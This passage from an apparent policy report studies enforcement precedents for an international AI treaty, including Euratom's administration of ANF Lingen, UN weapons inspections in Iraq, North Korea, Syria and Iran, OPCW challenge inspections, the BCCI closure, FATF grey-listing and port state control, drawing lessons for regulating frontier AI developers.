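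Article 81 lets the Commission send inspectors into any member state. It must consult the state only before an inspector's first assignment there. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. Government officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If someone refuses entry, the Commission applies for an order to the President of the European Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can itself order the inspection and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

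Under Article 82, the Commission can direct a member state to end a company's violation by a deadline and can take the state straight to the Court if it fails to do so. Article 83 also allows the Commission to punish the company by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing it under administration for up to four months, or taking away some or all of its nuclear material. Taking away the material comes closest to a containment order, since a fuel plant cannot operate without uranium.

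| | Baruch's authority (proposed 1946) | IAEA (1957) | Euratom (1958) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act on its orders | Its own staff, who would run the dangerous plants | The state | The company or the state |
| How inspectors get in | A general right under the treaty | An agreement with the state | A right under the treaty, backed by a court |
| Strongest measure | Punishment that no state could veto | Withdrawal of help and a report to the Security Council | Removal of nuclear material |
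| Initial support | Ten of twelve votes in a UN commission, but no treaty | Seventy signatories | Six members |

Euratom still depends on national governments for physical force. Its inspectors cannot break down a door, and member states must ensure that companies obey its sanctions. But unlike under the IAEA, a government that refuses to help is disobeying a court whose authority it has already accepted.

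### Uranium in the empty containers

The Commission used its power of administration in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH, or ANF Lingen, which made reactor fuel in north-western Germany. The company, which had about 200 employees, received uranium from its American parent in Richland, Washington, and sent back the empty containers. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records that it had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 without making the kind of mistake that followed.

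According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers moved a pallet with two containers on 8 May so that they could remove one box of uranium pellets. Someone then left the pallet outside, near the storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it. The containers still held three boxes, with about 147 kilograms of material enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95 per cent.

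Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. He saw labels warning of radioactive material, assumed the containers were empty and replaced the warnings with labels marking them as empty. An ordinary haulage company drove the shipment to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane took it to Seattle. It reached Richland by road on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. ANF Lingen, which had not noticed that the uranium was missing, informed the Commission the next day. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material, and the Commission and the company later agreed that the shipment had posed no radiation risk to staff or the environment.

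The company should have told the Commission about the export at least eight working days before preparing the material for shipment. Its records should also have shown where the uranium was. The Commission accepted that nobody had acted deliberately, and the annual stock check had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1 per cent. But the Commission considered the violation serious because the amount was significant and someone could have enriched the uranium further for strategic use. The company had also lacked back-up checks that would have caught a series of careless mistakes. The Commission decided that a warning was too mild and ordered four months of administration.

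The Commission and the German government had to agree on who would run it, and Germany gave its agreement by letter on 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada as his deputies, from 21 August to 21 December. They could enter every office, read every document, bring in outside help and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. Their task was limited to safeguards. They were to check the company's internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them, then report to the Commission within eight days of finishing. The Commission addressed both decisions to the company and only notified Germany of them.

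ANF Lingen asked the Court to annul the decisions on 6 October. Under Article 83 such an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, so in November the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The company replied that ordinary inspections would have been enough and that it had already tightened its procedures by marking emptied boxes and checking supposedly empty containers for radiation. But it did not object to the administrators finishing their four months. The Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

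The main case took another two years, ending with the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993) summarises the reasoning. ANF Lingen argued that an accidental export could not be a serious violation. The Court answered that the accounting rules were essential to Euratom's work and that the company's failure had prevented the Commission from knowing how much material the company held. ANF Lingen also argued that the violation was over by the time the Commission acted. The Court found no such limit in Article 83, which was also meant to prevent future violations.

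Finally, the company argued that the sanction was disproportionate because it had cooperated and the administrators had only made some recommendations. The Court disagreed and upheld the sanction. Administrators could impose specific measures against the management's will, while inspectors could only check the accounts. It was also not clear that the company's own improvements would have satisfied the Commission without the sanction.

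For AI, the most useful part of the case is the power to instruct staff. Administrators with the same authority inside a frontier developer could, without the chief executive's agreement, tell an engineer to stop a training run or restrict access to the weights. But the procedure was much too slow for an emergency. The administrators started work 97 days after the company reported the export, and a company that fought harder could have used its appeal to delay them further. An AI treaty would need to keep a containment order in force during an appeal unless a judge lifted it.

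The Commission has also imposed lighter penalties under Article 83. In 1991 its inspectors found unrecorded transfers of uranium at Dounreay, a British nuclear site in Scotland. The operator then found a large gap between its records and its actual stock, shut down the recovery plant responsible and told the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) imposed only a warning, partly because the plant had already stopped. The operator had to report its planned repairs at least two weeks before resuming normal operation, and the Commission threatened further sanctions if the faults remained. A regulator could set a similar condition for an AI developer that pauses training after an accident, which would give the regulator time to check the fixes before training resumes.

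The European Commission warned the operator of Sellafield, another British site, about its accounting in *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006), and did the same to a Portuguese research centre in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021). It required both operators to report on their corrections. These are modest uses of its power, and companies know that it can go further.

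### Which of Euratom's conditions AI meets

Six governments could accept this arrangement more easily than seventy could have. They were already building a common market together, and they hoped to benefit from Euratom, whose official purpose is to help the nuclear industry grow. The small number mattered most at the beginning. Britain and Portugal accepted Euratom's powers later, when they joined the European Communities. A strict AI agreement could start the same way, with a few members and benefits that others want.

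An agreement between only two countries, the United States and China, would cover most of the leading frontier AI developers. But they are rivals, and each suspects the other of seeking a military advantage, so their situation is closer to the one Baruch faced than to that of Euratom's founders, who were partners. A smaller agreement among friendly states would be easier to reach, but it would leave out at least one of the two countries that matter most. Members can also leave, as Britain left Euratom in January 2020, and Dounreay and Sellafield are no longer under Euratom's safeguards.

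The United States and China, the main home states of AI developers, share no court whose president could order inspectors into a data centre within three days. The European Union has a shared court, but no frontier developer is based there. Creating a court for the United States and China might be harder than agreeing on the technical rules, because both governments would have to promise in advance to enforce its decisions against their own companies.

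Euratom's members also agreed that the Community would own their special fissile material, which includes enriched uranium and plutonium, while companies would keep the right to use it. Community ownership makes it easier to justify taking material away, but in the ANF Lingen and Dounreay cases the Commission relied on the companies' duties to keep records and report their activities rather than on ownership. An AI treaty could impose similar duties without transferring ownership of anything.

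Uranium's physical form probably mattered more. Workers can count and weigh uranium, and what went to Richland by mistake was then missing from Lingen. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was and a stock check finds nothing missing. Advanced chips are more like uranium. An international body could keep a register of them, own some of them, or have them switched off as a sanction, which would limit the developer's ability to train and run models.

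Euratom's founders also exempted their weapons programmes from its safeguards, which do not cover material that a state is processing for defence or has stored at a military base. The military and civil parts of the Dounreay site were physically separate, so inspectors could work in the civil part without entering the military part. A frontier model, by contrast, can serve military and civilian users from the same weights and machines. If states demanded a similar exemption for AI, it could remove the most capable systems from inspection altogether.

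Foreign ownership also complicates enforcement. The Commission could act against ANF Lingen, despite its American parent, because the plant was in Germany, but it had no power over Richland. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in a later case about Brazilian uranium stored in Germany, an adviser to the Court concluded that the foreign owner did not need the Commission's permission to export it. If an AI developer had only a sales office in a member state and kept its engineers and weights elsewhere, administrators sent to that office could read the contracts but might find nobody who could stop the model.

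In the water company example, a treaty like Euratom's would help D only if A and B had also joined. Its administrators could then enter the developer's headquarters in A, and its inspectors could enter the cluster in B. But A would still have to agree to the choice of administrators, and could keep them out by refusing every name. Germany agreed two weeks after the Commission's decision, in a case about misplaced boxes at a fuel plant with 200 employees. A government that regards its leading AI company as a strategic asset would have much more reason to refuse.

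## 1990 to 2025: the Security Council and weapons inspectors

When the IAEA's Board reports a state for breaking its safeguards agreement, the case goes to the UN Security Council, which can give binding orders to all 193 UN members. Between 1991 and 2025 the Council dealt with weapons programmes in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. Iraq lost almost all its banned weapons. Syria gave up the chemical stockpile it had declared but kept using chemical weapons. North Korea built a nuclear bomb, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

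### From a finding to the use of force

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Before using them, the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the phrase for civil wars, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. A threat can exist before anyone has been harmed, so the Council has more freedom to act early than a single state relying on the effects principle.

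Under Article 40 the Council may call on the parties to accept provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without settling who is right. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport and "other means of communication". If the Council considers that these have failed or would fail, it may use force under Article 42. The Charter's drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council by special agreement. No state has signed one, so the Council authorises willing governments to use force instead.

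Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts their Charter obligations above their other treaties. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand over the two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Libya argued before the International Court of Justice that an aviation treaty allowed it to try the men itself. The court declined to protect Libya from the order while the case continued, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. Libya surrendered the men in 1999, after seven years of sanctions.

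A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it, even when the measure is aimed at that member. If a dangerous AI developer were based in the United States or China, its home state could block the finding under Article 39 and every later step.

The Council also normally addresses its orders to governments, so an order to close a plant reaches the plant's manager only if the government passes it on or has agreed to let inspectors act on site.

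### Iraq: inspectors who could go anywhere

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition authorised by the UN Security Council drove it out early the next year. The Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It had fifteen days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

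The right to choose sites was a response to an earlier failure. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq regularly before the war but saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared. They missed a large secret uranium enrichment programme, even though part of it was at a site they visited.

Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries leaving a military site with enrichment equipment. In September more than forty inspectors refused to hand back documents about the bomb programme. Iraqi officials held them in a Baghdad car park for four days, but the inspectors kept the documents.

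Aerial photographs from an American spy plane and sales records from Iraq's foreign suppliers gave UNSCOM evidence independent of Iraq's declarations. In 1995 it used the sales records to press Iraq into admitting that it had made biological agents. Iraq did not admit that it had loaded them into bombs and missiles until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

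By then the Council was divided. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1996, the Council passed a resolution, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, that deplored the refusal and demanded access but added no new penalty. The United States also removed much of Iraq's reason to cooperate when its Secretary of State said in 1997 that disarmament alone would not be enough to end sanctions. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which confirmed one of Iraq's complaints.

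Weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while American troops were gathering in the region, and Iraq gave the inspectors much better access than before. They found no stockpiles and asked for several more months, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its remaining chemical stockpile in 1991 without keeping proper records.

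The inspections had therefore worked better than almost anyone realised, but Iraq could not prove that it no longer had the weapons. An AI developer that says it has deleted a model's weights would have the same difficulty.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea accepted full safeguards in 1992. The IAEA's samples soon suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The Agency asked to see two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. According to the IAEA, the Director General invoked a special inspection procedure in February 1993. This procedure lets the Agency request access beyond the usual places when it cannot otherwise do its job.

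North Korea refused again and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained from the vote.

A year later North Korea blocked inspectors again, and the Board found a further breach. According to *Completion of inspections urged*, the Council asked the two Koreas to resume talks and said it would return to the matter if necessary. The United States then negotiated a freeze of the plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plants until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The Council first imposed Chapter VII sanctions over the nuclear programme in October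 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb.

The Iraqi and North Korean cases persuaded IAEA members to widen ordinary inspections. In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that does so must report more of its nuclear industry, including workshops that make centrifuge parts but handle no uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They may also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work long after the equipment has gone.

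More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but the Agency cannot impose one. North Korea has never had one. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when its dispute with Western governments worsened. An AI treaty could copy the protocol's short-notice inspections and wider reporting, but it would still not cover any state that chose not to sign.

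### Syria: the declared stockpile and the rest

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then agreed a disarmament plan with the Americans, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, adopted a timetable for eliminating all of Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. The Security Council made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. Inspectors could visit any site in Syria that they or another OPCW member state suspected.

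Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces took them to the port of Latakia during a civil war, and foreign ships carried them away. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The last shipment left in June 2014, more than four months after the OPCW's removal deadline.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile. Resolution 2118 provided for Chapter VII measures if Syria broke its promises, but imposing them required another vote. Russia vetoed sanctions in 2017 and later that year ended a joint investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The OPCW's members could impose only mild penalties themselves. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's rights to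 vote and hold office, according to the American think tank FDD (2025).

Inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. They visited more than twenty locations in the year from March 2025 and collected over 6,000 documents, according to a speaker in Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Chemical weapons experts from the old government told them where to find undeclared items. The OPCW (2026) reported that some of these items might count as chemical weapons. By September 2026 the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in what Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called the first such effort since 2014.

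*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid. The shortfall might force the OPCW to pause its work in Syria at a time when the Syrian government wants it done.

### Iran: sanctions that return without a vote

Iran's case followed the Charter's steps closely. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. In July the Council required Iran under Article 40 to suspend uranium enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions under Article 41. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at the time and about 19,000 by 2013.

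In a 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement also set out how to settle disputes over access to suspicious sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within fourteen days, five of the eight parties could decide the matter within another seven, and Iran then had three days to comply. No single party, including Iran, had a veto. A delay of 24 days is tolerable for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to clean up, but a developer could delete or move a model's weights in much less time.

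The negotiators also found a way around the Security Council veto, through a procedure diplomats call a snapback. A party could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the Council then had thirty days to vote to keep the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block their return.

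The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August. On 19 September four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to a United Nations meeting record. The UN sanctions returned at the end of the month. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* lists six revived resolutions, which again forbid Iran to enrich uranium.

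The snapback legally reinstated the sanctions but did not restore inspections. In June 2025 Iran held 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA has since lost track of it, according to a European Union statement. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. The Council had never appointed those experts, because doing so required consensus. A penalty that cannot be vetoed can therefore still depend on the cooperation of states that would have vetoed it.

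### Orders to every state

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council began to make general rules. In Resolution 1373 it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. The order named no country and had no end date. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had joined by then.

The Security Council did something similar in April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 after the exposure of a Pakistani engineer's network that had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to have laws that stop private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their export. The resolution is an unusually close precedent for AI because it concerns dangerous technology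 in private hands and covers countries that never joined the weapons treaties.

India and Pakistan objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. The Charter gives it emergency powers to deal with threats to the peace, while states normally make general law through treaties. Fifteen governments were now writing permanent rules for all the others, and the five permanent members could veto any rule they did not want applied to themselves. Supporters answered that Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a particular country, and that a treaty would take years and leave out the states that mattered most.

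The supporters largely won the legal argument. Pakistan, then on the Council, voted for Resolution 1540 despite its doubts, and almost every state has since reported on how it is carrying out the resolution. But the Council let each government choose its own "appropriate effective" laws and set no penalty for poor ones, so a country can pass a statute, report it and do little to enforce it.

### How a UN list reaches a bank account

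The Council can also sanction private individuals and companies. A committee with one member from each Council state adds names to a sanctions list by consensus, and every government must then freeze the assets of those on it. The Iran lists included a large state-owned bank and firms that worked on centrifuges.

The committee has no power over banks, so it depends on national law. In the European Union, a regulation makes the list directly binding on every bank. In the United States, the President issues an order and the Treasury blocks the assets. A bank that keeps serving a listed customer breaks domestic law, and domestic prosecutors can act against it.

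Courts can interrupt this process, as the case of Yassin Kadi shows. The committee listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaeda in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without giving him the evidence or a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. The court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN order, though it did not claim to review the Council's decision itself. It gave the EU three months to correct the procedure.

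The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze in place, so he sued again. The committee removed him from the list in 2012. In 2013 the Court again ruled for him, holding that at least one of the reasons must have a solid factual basis and that judges must be able to check it. The litigation led the Security Council to appoint an ombudsperson in 2010 to examine requests for removal, but only for the list covering Al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State.

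A Council decision to freeze an AI developer's assets would face the same review in Europe. Governments would need evidence they could show judges, but early warnings about a dangerous model may come from intelligence agencies that refuse to disclose their sources. Because advance notice would let the target move its money, the Court does allow a freeze to take effect before reasons are given, which would suit an emergency order.

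### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It binds companies through national laws, which each party must pass and must also apply to its citizens abroad. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. Plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice, and plants that handle less dangerous ones get at least 120 hours.

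The American law, passed in 1998, lets a private owner refuse consent to an inspection for any reason or none. For a routine inspection, the government must then get an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge by showing that it chose the plant under reasonable and neutral criteria. The law also lets the President refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The convention gives no such power, and other parties could claim the same exception. The law also forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories.

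These clauses matter for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Its constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches, so a treaty on data-centre inspections would probably need similar warrants. The Senate approved the chemical treaty only with 28 conditions, and it might well insist on a presidential veto again.

The convention provides for challenge inspections when there is a serious suspicion. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, including in a private building, and the inspected party has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, meaning at least 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

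| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Executive Council votes to stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of the request |
| OPCW warns the target state | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| Target state brings them to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| Target state lets them inside | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless both sides extend it |

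To protect secrets, the target state may limit what inspectors see. It can cover equipment and log off computers if it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. In the United States, if the owner of a private site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A foreign government's suspicion might not be enough to obtain one.

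No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW trains for one, but many governments have not made the arrangements the convention requires. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not provided information about radio frequencies inspectors could use.

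Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, probably because an accuser may have to reveal intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. Governments have also had gentler options, such as inviting OPCW experts to help. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after an attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies should have used the procedure instead of bombing Syrian sites.

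The OPCW's staff cannot fill this gap because they have no authority to open an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) told its members. In November 2026 the organisation was considering allegations that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that some states had asked Sudan for an explanation under the article of the convention that also provides for challenge inspections.

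### When governments let inspectors in

Threats of force got inspectors into Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2013, when each government could hope to avoid an attack by cooperating. Actual attacks had the opposite effect. Inspectors lost their access to Iraq after the 1998 air strikes, and in February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the previous year's attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment*.

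Rewards mattered as much. Iran accepted its strictest inspections under the 2015 nuclear agreement in exchange for sanctions relief, and North Korea froze its reactor in exchange for fuel. Iraq had less reason to cooperate once the United States said that disarmament would not end sanctions. Iran kept to the 2015 limits for a year after the United States left the agreement, then began to break them. A developer's home state would also want to know what it would gain by opening a data centre to inspectors, and whether the offer would survive a change of government in the country that made it.

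Inspectors did best when they had information that the target did not control, such as sales records, samples and the testimony of defectors. Some similar evidence should exist for AI, since chip sales, electricity use and former employees could all point to an undeclared training run. On-site findings would be less reliable. Inspectors could photograph the lorries Iraq needed to move its enrichment equipment, but a developer could copy its weights abroad over the network during the 108 hours that a challenge inspection allows.

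The permanent members also have to stay united for years, which they have rarely managed. When they were united, they acted against countries far weaker than themselves. The Council has never sent inspectors into a permanent member against its will, and the United States and China are both permanent members.

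## 1991 to 2026: banks, ships, airlines and seabed miners that work between jurisdictions

The Security Council normally gives its orders to governments. Banks, shipowners, airlines and mining companies are private firms, and some have spread their operations across several countries so that no single state fully controls them. A frontier AI developer could do the same. Governments have found ways to stop such firms, mostly by acting on whatever part of the business they can reach.

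### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had more than 400 offices in 69 countries. According to Herring's *BCCI & Barings*, a holding company in Luxembourg owned two banks. One was licensed in Luxembourg and had 47 branches in 13 countries, including 24 in Britain. The other was licensed in the Cayman Islands and had 63 branches in 28 countries. For most of BCCI's life, managers in London made most of the decisions for both banks. Until the late 1980s each bank had its own auditor, so no outsider checked the two sets of books together. BCCI had apparently falsified its accounts ever since its foundation in 1972.

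Under the Basel Concordat, an understanding among bank supervisors, Luxembourg was responsible for overseeing all of BCCI. But BCCI did no banking business in Luxembourg, and the government there did not insure BCCI's deposits, so the local supervisor had little reason to look closely. It also lacked the staff to follow a bank in 69 countries. It asked the Bank of England to take over, but the Bank of England refused to supervise the worldwide business of a bank it had not licensed. An AI developer that incorporated in a small state could leave the regulator there in the same position, willing to act but unable to understand what the company was doing elsewhere.

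Countries lost most of their influence over BCCI once they let it open branches. A supervisor can turn away a new bank fairly easily, but to withdraw a licence it usually has to prove in court that the bank is insolvent or has seriously broken the law. Seven jurisdictions set up a "college" to share what they knew about BCCI. The United States attended occasionally as an observer, and most of the other countries with BCCI offices learned nothing from it. Herring calls the arrangement "wholly inadequate".

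In June 1990 Luxembourg gave BCCI a year to leave. Investors in Abu Dhabi took control and proposed splitting the group into three banks, but none of the three prospective host countries would agree to supervise the whole group. Meanwhile, American authorities were investigating money laundering and BCCI's secret ownership of American banks. On 22 June 1991 the auditors Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report describing massive fraud.

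Thirteen days later, at midday on 5 July, the Bank of England asked a London court to appoint a provisional liquidator. The authorities in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands took parallel action, and the United States and many other countries quickly followed. Each government used its own law against BCCI's offices on its own soil, and no international body ordered the closure. Because the governments acted almost simultaneously, BCCI's managers had little chance to move money out of reach.

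The authorities cooperated less well afterwards. BCCI owed its creditors more than £10 billion (Leighton, *Rounding up the black sheep*). American law treated the bank's local offices as a separate bank and gave their creditors priority, while British and Luxembourg law treated all the creditors as one group.

In the water company example, A, B and C could copy the joint closure by stopping the developer's training cluster and servers at the same hour. They would have to agree on the plan beforehand, because thirteen days would be far too long to leave an agent running. They would also have to find every copy of the weights.

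Later reforms addressed the failure to supervise the group. Under consolidated supervision, one authority examines a banking group's worldwide business using its combined accounts. In July 1992 the Basel Committee of bank supervisors decided that a bank should need permission from both its home supervisor and the host country to open a foreign branch. A host that distrusts the home supervisor can demand changes or close the branch. The United States had given the Federal Reserve more power over foreign banks in 1991. The European Union later required supervisors to block corporate structures that prevent proper oversight.

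The Basel Committee's standards matter, though they are not a treaty, because governments write them into national law, and a bank that wants to work in New York or Frankfurt has to satisfy the supervisors there. Those supervisors can now refuse a bank entry because nobody is able to check the whole banking group, without having to prove fraud. A country could similarly refuse to let a foreign AI developer sell its models there unless a competent regulator in the developer's home country can inspect all of its training clusters, including those abroad.

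A clear home supervisor is not enough, however. Barings, a British bank with a much more transparent structure than BCCI, collapsed in 1995 after one employee in Singapore hid enormous losses.

### The money-laundering list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries rather than on firms. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members and publishes forty recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers. No treaty gives it power over anyone, and it cannot fine a bank or a state.

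Officials from other governments assess how well a country follows the recommendations. If the results are poor and the country does not improve, FATF members may put it on the "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF then asks all countries to protect their banks against these countries. The members decide by consensus.

The European Union largely copies the FATF's grey list into its own law, which requires banks to make extra checks on every customer from a listed country. The FATF itself does not ask for this. The checks cost money, so a bank may delay a payment or drop a customer it considers too much trouble.

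Economists disagree about how much grey-listing harms a country's economy. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3 per cent of GDP and portfolio investment by 2.9 per cent.

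Other studies found less effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) looked at international payment messages between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) examined cross-border banking in 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general effect.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. All of them also struggle to isolate the effect of listing, because the FATF lists countries with weak laws and poor enforcement, which investors may be leaving anyway. Statistical controls reduce this problem without removing it. Listing seems likely to do some economic damage, but the 7.6 per cent figure is probably not a safe prediction for any particular country.

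Whether governments change their behaviour matters more to a regulator. The political scientist Julia Morse tested this in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) by comparing when countries criminalised terrorist financing as the FATF wanted. Listed countries did so sooner. Morse argues that much of the pressure came from banks and investors, and describes how this worked in Thailand.

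Her study measures whether governments pass laws, but a government can pass a law to get off the list and then seldom use it. Listed countries also come under diplomatic pressure and receive technical help, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effects of market reactions. In the period she studied, the FATF normally reviewed countries that had failed at least ten of its sixteen most important recommendations, so those countries had more laws left to pass.

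The list works poorly against both isolated countries and powerful ones. North Korea and Iran have spent years on the black list, but they were already so isolated that they had little left to lose. The United States has never been listed, although its 2016 assessment gave it the lowest grade for failing to record who really owns companies. The FATF decides by consensus, which makes it very hard to list a major member. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite requests from Ukraine.

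Some proposals for certifying jurisdictions for AI borrow from this design, giving cloud companies and chip suppliers the role of the banks. These suppliers could refuse customers in a country that does not regulate its developers properly. But many of the most important suppliers are American, so the threat would be weakest against the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

### Ships that have to come into port

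A shipowner in Greece can register a vessel in Liberia and hire a crew from the Philippines. On the high seas, normally only the country of registration, called the flag state, may enforce rules on board. Some flag states earn fees from ships that rarely visit them, so these states have little reason to be strict.

In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports under common rules, and other regions made similar agreements. Inspectors check each ship's certificates, equipment and crew against the main safety and pollution treaties. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and in Europe a ship with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the group.

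The main treaties prevent owners from escaping their standards by choosing a flag state that never joined. They require that ships of non-parties receive "no more favourable treatment" than ships of parties. These ships must therefore meet the same standards to use a party's port, even though their flag states have accepted no obligations. This is lawful because a state has authority over its own ports and can set conditions for entry. Inspectors can enforce the standards without the flag state's cooperation by stopping the ship from leaving.

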